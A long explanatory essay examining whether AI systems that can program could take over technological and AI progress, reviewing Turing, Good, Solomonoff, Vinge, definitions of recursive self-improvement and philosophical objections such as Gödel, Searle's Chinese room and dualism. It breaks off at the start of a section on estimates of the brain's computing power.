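# Whether machines could take over technological progress once they can program

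## The argument and where it came from

The automation of technological progress is the idea that machines could take over the work of inventing and improving technology. One common argument for it has two parts. First, the brain is a physical system, so a machine should be able to match the intellectual work that brains do. Second, once machines can write programs, progress that depends on software could continue without people, including progress in the programs that make the machines intelligent. Mathematicians and computer scientists set out most of this argument between 1950 and 1965, but no machine could program well enough to test it until the 2020s, when AI systems began to write large amounts of working software.

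### Programs, computers and language models

An algorithm is an exact series of steps for reaching a result, such as long division. A program is one or more algorithms, usually many, in a form that a computer can carry out. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a digital computer in terms that still hold. It has a store for information, an executive unit that performs single operations such as an addition, and a control that ensures the machine carries out its instructions in the right order. The instructions are kept in the store with everything else. In Turing's example, the number 6809430217 tells the machine to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The 17 at the end is the code for that operation. A program is therefore data, and one program can produce or alter another just as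 it can produce a table of sums.

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Turing concluded that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new job, because one machine can be programmed to do them all.

The programs at issue today are mostly language models. A language model takes text and computes which words, or pieces of words, are likely to come next. By repeating that step, it produces answers, essays and code. Its rules come from training rather than being written by hand. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, so that it gets better at predicting a huge body of text. Later rounds train it to produce output that scores well, such as code that passes its tests.

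A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects code by itself over many steps. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count a model as an agent only when it can use tools, observe the result of its last action and continue until some stopping condition, rather than answering once. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Running and testing agents takes computing power, which is the amount of calculation available for training AI systems, running them or experimenting with them.

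### Six premises

The argument is easier to examine in pieces.

1. A physical system, the brain, does human intellectual work.
2. A computer can in principle reproduce what that system does.
3. People can build such a machine with computing power and effort that they can attain.
4. Programming is intellectual work, so machines can come to do it as well as people.
5. Software progress consists of devising, writing and testing programs, so machines can take it over, including the improvement of AI itself.
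6. Enough of technology depends on software for this to automate technological progress at large.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the brain argument, and the step from "in principle" in premise 2 to "attainable" in premise 3 is easy to overlook. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out the difference at a panel discussion in 1961. Muehlhauser (2016) reprints his remarks in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Shannon said that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. He added that one machine usually imitates another very slowly, and that the imitation requires a complete description of the original, which nobody had for the brain. Both reservations concern premise 3, but they are strongest against a plan to copy a brain. Premise 3 does not strictly need a copy, since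 a machine that did the same intellectual work by other means would satisfy it.

Machines already program, which supports premise 4 without relying on any claim about brains. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's own software as of May 2026, a figure Chen and colleagues repeat with the word "reportedly". The company was measuring its own work, and the share of code Claude wrote doesn't measure how much of the difficult work it did. Still, anyone who believes that thought requires an immaterial soul, or that brains do something no computer can do, has to account for working programs that a machine wrote.

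If the brain argument is sound, machines could do anything a human programmer does. Observing coding agents shows only what they have managed so far. It leaves open whether they will be able to do the rest of a programmer's work, such as working out what a customer needs or noticing that the specification is wrong.

The argument depends heavily on the word "consists" in premise 5. If better software also requires things that programming cannot supply, such as more chips to run experiments on, machines could do all the programming and the supply of chips would still limit how fast software improved. Premise 6 is more a claim about the economy than about computers, and a person could accept the other five premises and reject it.

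### What "take over" can mean

People often cite evidence for one sense of "take over" as if it settled another. In the weakest sense, machines do most of the work while people decide what to work on and judge the results. The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider expected this arrangement in 1960. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, men set the goals, form the hypotheses and do the evaluating, and computers do whatever work people can reduce to routine.

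In a stronger sense of "take over", machines also choose the work, deciding which problem is worth a month, which odd result to follow up, and when to give up on an approach. In the strongest sense, the process needs no people at all.

Anthropic's account of its own position shows why the difference matters. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the company's systems are far along in carrying out work but still limited in choosing which research problems matter. A firm can therefore report in the same essay that a machine writes most of its code and that people still direct the research. Only the strongest sense would justify the claim that technology could go on without people.

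Automation also differs from acceleration. If machines replaced every AI researcher tomorrow and worked exactly as fast as the people had, research would be fully automated but no quicker. If they worked three times as fast and stayed at that speed, progress would be quicker but would not be speeding up. Progress speeds up only if each round of improvement brings the next one sooner, even if the next one is harder to find. Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that speeds up even when people, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. None of the six premises implies this, so one can accept them all and still expect machines to do research at a steady, unremarkable pace.

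### From Turing to Vinge

Most people know Turing's 1950 paper for the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by typed questions alone, and much of the paper consists of replies to objections. The proposal relevant to automation comes near the end. Turing thought the main obstacle to building a machine that could play the game well was programming. He wanted a faster method, because he produced about a thousand digits of program a day and estimated that some sixty workers at that rate would need fifty years to finish the job, even if they never threw anything away. That comes to about a billion digits, which is also the storage he thought such a machine would need.

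Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so the program might be short. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this to evolution: the machine's structure stands for the hereditary material, changes to it for mutations, and the experimenter's judgment for natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can usually think of a change to fix it. Rewards and punishments would be only part of the teaching, because each one conveys so little information. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is also a fair description of the people who train language models.

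Turing also mentioned, while answering an objection, that a machine might help write its own programs. He called this one of the "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". The idea is close to premise 5, but he did not develop it.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep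 it under control.

Good was replying in part to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good answered that whoever could build a machine of ordinary intelligence could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He did not explain how he arrived at the factor of two. The main gap in his argument is that he did not consider that each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

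Good's argument starts from a machine that outdoes people at everything. It doesn't need premise 6, because such a machine could do the rest of science and engineering too. The six-premise argument starts from a single skill, programming. That is an easier starting point, but the argument's defenders then have to show how much else that skill would let a machine do.

Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine inference, tried to put dates and equations to the process. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) listed milestones, including a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement. He reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their program, the General Problem Solver, to improve its own methods, and that Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which did well in several fields, had failed to find good rules of thumb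 for itself. Later milestones were a machine with the capacity of the whole community of computer scientists, and then one with many times that capacity.

For the last stretch Solomonoff wrote two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both equal to 1 at the start. Let R be yearly spending on machines, in units such that R = 1 would buy one whole community's worth in a year at the starting price. Then

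dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The left-hand equation means that the community grows by what the money buys. In the other, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community; Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would halve the price every four years. Together they give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because growth depends on the square of c, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time: 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1, and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines of human capacity would cost 100 million dollars by about 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on (R = 0.1) would bring the community to infinite size in about 2036. He did not expect infinite growth, noting that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and settled on a hundredfold increase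 over those eleven years.

The feedback in this model works through the price of hardware. The model doesn't include better programs as a separate factor, and it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always makes computing get cheaper twice as fast. It describes acceleration in the spirit of Good's argument, but covers software improving software only indirectly.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its widest audience. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

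### How the early forecasts turned out

The forecasts that have come due were mostly far too early. In 1950 Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questions, but no machine could do this by 2000. Good revised his dates repeatedly. According to Muehlhauser, in 1959 he guessed twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", in 1962 he named 1978, in 1965 he said "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he gave about 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates have passed, though Vinge's outer date of 2030 and Solomonoff's 2036 have not.

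The most famous failed forecast is Herbert Simon's statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Writers usually quote it from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and argues that it sounds less wild in context. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which their relative advantage was greatest, such as handling rough and changeable surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service. This softens his forecast about employment but does little to soften the technical claim, which he made without qualification and which was wrong by 1980 or 1985, depending on the starting date. He also forecast in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, which happened after forty.

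Not everyone shared the optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty years. One notorious forecast may also have been made up. *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had promised a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

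These failures count against confident dates, and so against any easy version of premise 3. They don't affect whether the brain is physical or whether a computer could reproduce what it does. But one of the old mistakes is similar to the present argument. Muehlhauser cites a history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, which says the first AI researchers believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. The machines that later mastered chess could do little else. Programming is a better candidate than chess because programs have so many uses, but arguing from one skill to all of technology is a similar bet, so premises 5 and 6 need their own evidence.

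### Recursive self-improvement

Many people in the current debate call the process that Good described "recursive self-improvement". Broadly, the phrase means that AI systems improve AI systems, which then do the next round of improving. People define it differently in detail, and two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the definitions in a July 2026 note. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the phrase to any case where what models can do feeds back into how models improve. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Favaro and Clark, of Anthropic, reserve it for fully autonomous growth. A laboratory whose agents wrote most of the code while its staff picked every project would meet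 the first of these definitions but not Favaro and Clark's.

The METR researchers stopped using the phrase in a technical sense just after writing a paper on the economics of the subject with seven other economists. They now measure how strong the feedback is and ask whether it is enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

Chen and colleagues divide the field by what the system changes. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external standard, such as a set of tests. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also changes the standard or the process it uses to improve, and nothing external constrains it. They grade human involvement separately, by whether a person reviews every change, only audits the results of an automatic check, or takes no part. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey concern bounded self-refinement with people auditing the results.

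Whether a machine counts as recursively self-improving can depend on whether the definition is based on growth rate or on what changes. A program that rewrote itself and its own tests without human oversight, but gained a little less from each round, would fit Chen and colleagues' description of open-ended recursive self-improvement. It would not count as recursive self-improvement by Lambert's standard, which is based on growth rate.

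## Whether a computer could do what a brain does

Every definition of recursive self-improvement assumes that a machine could do the intellectual work of improving a machine. The usual general argument for this is that the brain obeys physical law, and a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. On this argument, a simulation that gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs does the same intellectual work, so a computer could do any intellectual work that a person does.

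Requiring a simulation to give "the same outputs for the same inputs" is too strict, because no brain responds identically twice. A programmer who fixes the same bug on two mornings may write two different fixes. The simulation only has to write fixes she could have written and get them right about as often as she would.

### What Church and Turing claimed

Writers often support the simulation step by citing the Church–Turing thesis, but two quite different claims go by that name.

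The original, mathematical Church–Turing thesis is about arithmetic and logic. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately tried to define exactly what a person can calculate by following rules. An effective procedure is a finite list of clear instructions for turning some symbols into others that a clerk with pencil and paper could follow without any insight. A Turing machine is an idealised version of this clerk. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions determines what it does next. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that an effective procedure can.

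There is very good evidence that a machine can do any calculation a person can do by following rules. Turing argued that a clerk can distinguish only finitely many kinds of symbol, see only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind, so a machine can copy every step. Other logicians analysed calculation in different ways and all arrived at the same class of functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, nobody has found a counterexample.

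However, none of this evidence concerns brains. A clerk doing long division follows a procedure, but the clerk's neurons may not. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the philosopher Jack Copeland collected examples of people who missed this difference. Paul and Patricia Churchland, for instance, wrote that Turing's results entail that a standard computer with the right program can display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". But Turing had proved that there are well-defined patterns no Turing machine can produce, such as correct answers to whether each program will ever stop.

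### What the argument needs instead

The brain argument relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a universal computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. The physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed a version in 1985. Deutsch's version, in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), required perfect simulation of every finite physical system. He pointed out that a Turing machine could not achieve this in a world of classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and a Turing machine moves in discrete steps. Requiring simulation to any specified accuracy, rather than perfect simulation, removes that difficulty.

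Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats it as an open question whether the weaker version is true. One reason is a result published in 1981 by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed that a system obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and develop in a way that no Turing machine can compute. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature. General relativity also permits spacetimes in which an observer could learn the outcome of an endless computation in a finite time, though using one might require a huge rotating black hole and a machine that never broke down.

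On the other side, Robin Gandy (1980) proved that a Turing machine can simulate any mechanism that meets four conditions, which include a minimum size for its parts and a maximum speed for signals between them. His proof does not cover continuous systems, and critics have since described discrete systems that it does not cover either.

The physical thesis is therefore a hypothesis about nature. The brain argument needs only part of it, that a computer can simulate brains well enough to do their work. If a black hole made possible a computation that no ordinary computer can do, the physical thesis would be false, but that would not be evidence about neurons.

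The encyclopedia's entry on physical computation distinguishes a "bold" thesis about all physical processes from a "modest" one about processes that somebody could use to compute. The modest thesis fits this case better. It holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that such a usable process can. To count as usable, a process must have inputs and outputs that people can read without error, and a rule connecting them that people can state independently of the process. People must also be able to build the process, set it to a chosen input and repeat it, and it must run reliably. Every computer built so far is consistent with the modest thesis.

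Much intellectual work resembles a usable process, as when a programmer reads text and produces text. If her brain could reliably produce answers that no Turing machine could, it would be a hypercomputer, and nobody has shown that nature contains one. This is some reason to accept premise 2, but not proof. Copeland considers it an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no effective procedure can calculate.

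It would also be hard to show that a person had done something non-computable, because people live for a finite time and read and write finitely many symbols. In principle, someone could list every sequence of symbols that a person might read in the longest human life, with a suitable response beside each. A program could then look up the answers, so the behaviour in the list is computable, whatever produced it. Nobody could build the list, because there are about 10^143 different messages of just one hundred letters and spaces, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Non-computability in the strict sense concerns infinite collections of questions, which no one has ever answered, so the serious dispute is about whether a program of manageable size could produce the same behaviour.

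### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers has given the brain argument its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human. By "emulation" he means a simulation of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument then runs:

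1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Chalmers observes that every other organ appears to be a machine and sees no reason to think the brain is different. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or lack of interest.

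Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise that the brain can be emulated. The first is that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and that simulating the brain's processes closely enough amounts to emulating it. This argument relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, so any doubt about the thesis applies to the argument too. The second is that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, with no limit in sight.

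Only the record of science supports the words "before long". Chalmers has merged premise 2 of the six-premise argument with premise 3, the claim that people could actually build the machine.

Chalmers's step from emulation to AI rests largely on his definition of intelligence. For the purposes of the argument, he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. This definition suits the question of whether machines could take over technical work, because other people use a system's outputs, though some philosophers will think it leaves out too much of what intelligence is.

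### Replacing neurons one at a time

A well-known thought experiment reaches the same conclusion by replacing a brain's neurons one at a time. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron with a small device that responds to incoming signals by sending the same signals the neuron would have sent. The neighbouring neurons receive what they would have received anyway, so the rest of the brain carries on, and the person talks and works as before. The surgeons then replace the remaining neurons one by one, and the person's behaviour never changes. If each device only calculates a response, one big computer could do the calculations for all of them.

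The experiment assumes that the devices can reproduce everything a neuron contributes, including chemical signals and the slow growth of new connections as well as electrical pulses. Its last step also assumes that a computer can calculate what a single neuron does, which is premise 2 on a small scale, so the experiment doesn't prove premise 2. It does make the disagreement more definite, because a sceptic now has to say what a single cell does that no device could do in its place.

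People more often use the experiment to argue about consciousness. The futurist Ray Kurzweil noted that cochlear implants already do part of the auditory system's job, and asked what would prevent engineers from continuing through the rest of the brain while preserving the person's mental life. The philosopher John Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that Kurzweil had changed the subject. Devices that duplicated the brain's causal powers might well preserve consciousness, he thought, but they would do so because of their hardware, whereas Kurzweil had claimed that only the computation mattered. Chalmers disagrees with Searle, and holds that a system with the brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. His *Mind Uploading* (2014) mentions gradual replacement as one way people might eventually leave their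 biological brains, alongside scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer. Searle and Kurzweil disagreed about whether anyone would still be conscious after the last operation, but Searle was willing to grant, for the sake of argument, everything Kurzweil predicted about what machines would be able to do.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 proves that minds are not machines, and the mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. A formal system is a set of axioms together with exact rules for deriving sentences from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its denial. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system F powerful enough for arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G(F) that F cannot prove. Roughly, G(F) states that F does not prove G(F),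 so G(F) is true if F is consistent.

Lucas argues that he is not a machine. Suppose a machine does everything his mathematical mind does. A machine works by fixed rules, so some formal system F describes what it can prove. Gödel's theorem implies that it cannot prove G(F), but Lucas claims that he can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true. He could then do something the machine cannot. He applies the same argument to any machine and concludes that he is not one.

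The problem is in the step "I can see that G(F) is true". Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and the usual formal systems can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G(F) is true, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. But F here is a complete description of his own mathematical thinking, which nobody has written down and which would be far too complicated for him to check.

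There is also little reason to think that people are consistent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give an example in the textbook chapter *Philosophical Foundations*. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, which was widely accepted and helped get him elected to the Royal Society. Percy Heawood found a flaw in it in 1890, and nobody proved the theorem until 1977. Lucas replied to this sort of point in 1976 that people must assume their own consistency for thought to be possible at all. That may be true, but assuming something is different from knowing it, and a machine could make the same assumption about itself.

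Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so the comparison between people and machines fails if people sometimes contradict themselves. A machine that made mistakes about as often as a good mathematician does would not be consistent, and the theorem would not prevent it from asserting G(F) and being right.

Russell and Norvig add two replies. The first is that real computers have finite memory, so a very large system of simple logic can describe any of them, and such a system is too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. This is correct, but people have finite memories too, and Lucas was presumably comparing what each could do without such limits. The second reply, which is more convincing, uses the sentence "J. R. Lucas cannot consistently assert that this sentence is true." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, and nobody thinks him less intelligent for that.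 Turing made the related point in 1950 that a person might outdo one particular machine on that machine's own Gödel sentence without outdoing all machines at once.

Penrose also proposed that the ability he thought people had comes from quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers might then build artificial systems that exploit the same processes, since Penrose agrees that the brain is a mechanism of some kind. This reply keeps artificial intelligence possible but gives up premise 2, because the resulting machine would not be an ordinary computer. The reply would also weaken the later part of the automation argument. Anyone can copy a program in seconds, and a program can rewrite another program, but neither is true of a special physical device that has to be manufactured.

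### Continuous quantities, noise and quantum effects

One can doubt, without relying on Gödel, that computers could simulate brains. Membrane voltages and chemical concentrations seem to vary continuously, and almost all numbers on a continuous scale are non-computable, meaning that no program can keep printing their digits indefinitely. Taken literally, this means that a brain, like a falling stone, is full of quantities that a computer can't represent exactly.

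The endless digits of a continuous quantity would matter only if the brain used them. Mathematicians have defined neural networks that can compute more than any Turing machine, but according to the encyclopedia, those networks need connection strengths that are non-computable and exact to infinitely many decimal places. Networks with a finite number of units and ordinary precision cannot compute more than a Turing machine. To use the endless digits, a neuron would have to hold a value to unlimited precision while molecules collided with it, and there is no evidence that any physical system can do this.

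In his 1950 paper, Turing considered whether a digital computer could imitate the nervous system, which is continuous. He imagined asking a differential analyser for the value of pi. This machine solved equations using continuously varying quantities, so its answers were slightly inaccurate. A digital computer could imitate it by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. An interrogator would have great difficulty telling the two machines apart.

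The same method deals with randomness. If some events in the brain are truly random, as quantum mechanics suggests radioactive decay is, no program can predict their exact sequence. But a computer with a source of random numbers can produce a different sequence with the same statistics, and a person's skill at programming seems unlikely to depend on which of these sequences occurs.

Small errors are a more practical worry. A sceptical 2009 post about brain emulation in The New Atlantis, written after excited reporting about a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, warned that tiny errors in modelling the brain's basic unit might add up to wildly different behaviour. A physicist replied in the comments that neurons are too noisy for exact biological correctness to matter.

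I think the physicist is right about random errors. If noise already makes the details of a brain's activity unpredictable, and the person still thinks well, then errors smaller than the noise should do no more damage than the noise does. But he claimed too much, because this argument doesn't cover errors that always go the same way. A model that left out a chemical involved in forming memories would be wrong in the same direction in every cell, and the errors would not average out. So noise is a good reason to think that some finite level of detail is enough, but we can't tell from it what that level is.

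If neurons relied on standard quantum effects, an ordinary computer could still simulate them in principle, because a standard quantum computer can't compute anything that an ordinary computer can't. But quantum computers can calculate some things much faster than any known method on an ordinary computer, so an ordinary computer might be far too slow for the simulation to be useful, and engineers might need a quantum one. Only new physics of the sort that Penrose has in mind would refute premise 2.

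### Rules, originality and things machines can never do

Turing collected many objections that a machine could never do some particular thing, such as have a sense of humour, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. He suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were clumsy and built for narrow purposes. Some of the abilities on his list, such as learning from experience and doing something new, would affect the quality of a machine's work, but enjoying strawberries probably wouldn't.

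The objection that computers cannot produce anything new goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Turing replied that machines frequently surprised him. This answer is weak on its own, since people can be surprised by the consequences of their own instructions. His proposal for a child machine that learns from a teacher is a better answer, because the teacher would not have ordered each thing the machine did.

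Another objection is that a computer only follows rules, and human behaviour is too informal for rules to capture. No set of rules covers what to do in every situation. Turing answered by distinguishing rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A person without a complete set of rules to live by may still be subject to laws of nature, and a simulation needs only those laws.

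The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed the point about informality from 1972 onwards. He argued that experts do not work through rules. A chess grandmaster just sees which move to make. Russell and Norvig accept much of this as a criticism of programs that reason logically from hand-written facts and rules, but not as a criticism of computers. They also complain that Dreyfus never explains how the grandmaster comes to see the right move. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus himself allowed that the brain may be a mechanism that works below the level of symbols, as a neural network does. Language models are neural networks, and their rules come from training. So even if Dreyfus was right about expertise and about the AI of his time, a computer could still do an expert's work.

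### Searle and the Chinese room

Searle's objection is different, because he accepts that computers can simulate brains but denies that running the simulation would produce a mind. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, he says that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain in the same sense in which it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He bases this conclusion on Church's thesis, which is the mistake Copeland complains of, but others share it on better grounds.

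John Searle published his Chinese room argument in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in Chinese writing, which he sees only as shapes. He follows the rules to assemble other shapes and passes them out. If the rulebook is good enough, the people outside take him for a fluent speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle says a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. He argues that programs consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape, which is not enough to give the symbols meaning.

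The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this assumes its conclusion, because a second set of processes would now be running in the man's head, and they might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Philosophers still disagree about whether the reply succeeds.

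The dispute over Searle's argument may not need settling for automation, since his thought experiment assumes that the answers coming out of the room are good. In his review of Kurzweil, he applies the argument to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Searle says that the machine shuffled symbols that meant nothing to it and that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers, but Kasparov lost regardless of who gets the credit.

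Searle argues that nobody expects a simulation of the stomach to digest a pizza, so nobody should expect a simulation of the brain to be conscious. But Russell and Norvig observe that some simulations are the real thing. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, but a simulation of addition is addition, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. The two sides dispute whether consciousness is like digestion or like addition. The products of intellectual work are clearly like addition. A valid proof is valid even if a simulated mathematician wrote it, and a sorting program written by a simulated programmer sorts real lists.

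Someone might answer that good work requires real understanding, and that a machine without it will eventually make mistakes no competent person would. That could be true, but it is a prediction about performance rather than Searle's argument, and people can check it by looking at what machines produce.

### Biological naturalism

Searle calls his own view biological naturalism. He holds that brains cause consciousness through specific neurobiological processes, as stomachs cause digestion, and that anything else conscious must have equivalent causal powers. He thinks artificial hardware with a different chemistry could in principle have those powers. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a related view, that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism and would not arise merely because a machine became more intelligent.

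If Searle and Seth are right, a company could run a million simulated engineers and none of them would be conscious. This would matter a great deal morally, and also for jobs in which people want someone who actually feels something, such as comforting the bereaved. It would not affect whether the bridges those engineers designed stood up. Turing made a similar point in response to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who in 1949 had refused to call a machine the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing did not deny that consciousness was mysterious, but he doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery to find out what machines could do. He also remarked that people never observe each other's feelings directly, but politely assume that everyone thinks.

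### Is computation part of physics?

About ten years after his Chinese room argument, Searle argued separately that there is no fact of the matter about whether the brain is a computer. Engineers can build a computer from silicon, cogs or water pipes because it only needs states they can treat as 0s and 1s, but almost anything has such states. Searle said that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time, so by the textbook definition the wall is running WordStar. He concluded that computation, unlike mass, is something observers read into physical objects.

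Many philosophers reply that the textbook definition is too loose. A stricter one might require that the states cause one another in the right way, including in circumstances that do not arise. For example, pressing a different key on a real word processor would have produced a different letter, whereas nobody can type on the wall. Searle grants that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he thinks his main point survives, because a physical state would still count as a symbol only for someone who used it as one.

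Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't affect premise 2. The premise is only that a computer can reproduce what the brain does, and a computer can simulate a jet engine although a jet engine isn't a computer. Searle's argument is a problem for psychologists who hope to discover the brain's program, as one might discover the structure of a protein, but not for engineers who only want a machine that does the brain's work.

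### Dualism

Chalmers regards denying premise 1 as perhaps the most important objection left once the others have been answered. On the view associated with Descartes, the mind involves some non-physical processes that affect what the brain does. If nobody could emulate or artificially create these processes, human-level AI might be impossible.

The objection depends on both parts of the view. A dualist who thinks consciousness is non-physical but has no effect on neurons can accept the whole emulation argument, because physical causes would still account for everything a person writes or says. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he rejects the strong form because he finds little evidence for it. He adds that even if consciousness does influence behaviour, there is little reason to think its role is impossible to emulate. He still considers the question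 open, because so little is known about the brain and consciousness.

If the strong form were true, neurons somewhere in the brain would have to behave in ways that their physical surroundings did not explain, and scientists could look for this. Turing answered the theological version with a different argument. He wrote that if God gives souls to people, it would be a strange restriction on God's power to say that He could not give one to a machine. This is unlikely to persuade a believer who thinks God chose not to, but it shows that belief in souls doesn't by itself rule out thinking machines.

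### How little possibility costs

The case for premises 1 and 2 is good, though it depends on physics and could turn out to be wrong. It supports only a claim about what is possible, not about when or how it could be done or what it would cost. Russell and Norvig illustrate how impractical a possible method can be. A computer with k bits of storage can hold exactly 2^k different programs, so listing them all and testing each in turn is certain to find the best one. But for 1,000 bits, which is less storage than this paragraph would take up, the list has about 10^301 entries, far too many to test.

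Premise 2 of the brain argument sets no limit on time or memory, so a simulated programmer who needed a century of computing to think for one second would satisfy it, despite being too slow to do any job. The argument also gives no reason to expect anything better than a human. Chalmers points out that making an accurate emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent, so surpassing humans would take faster hardware, changes to the emulated brain or some other method. In 2010 he put the odds of human-level AI before 2100 at better than even, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades because nobody had yet come close to finding the right algorithms.

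## Whether such a machine can be built in practice

Premise 3 requires an affordable computer fast enough to do human intellectual work, and a program for it to run. Computers are probably fast enough already, so most of the disagreement is about the program.

### How much computing the brain's work takes

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and tried several ways of estimating the answer. He measured computing power in floating point operations, which are single arithmetic steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. His main method starts from the signals that brain cells send each other.

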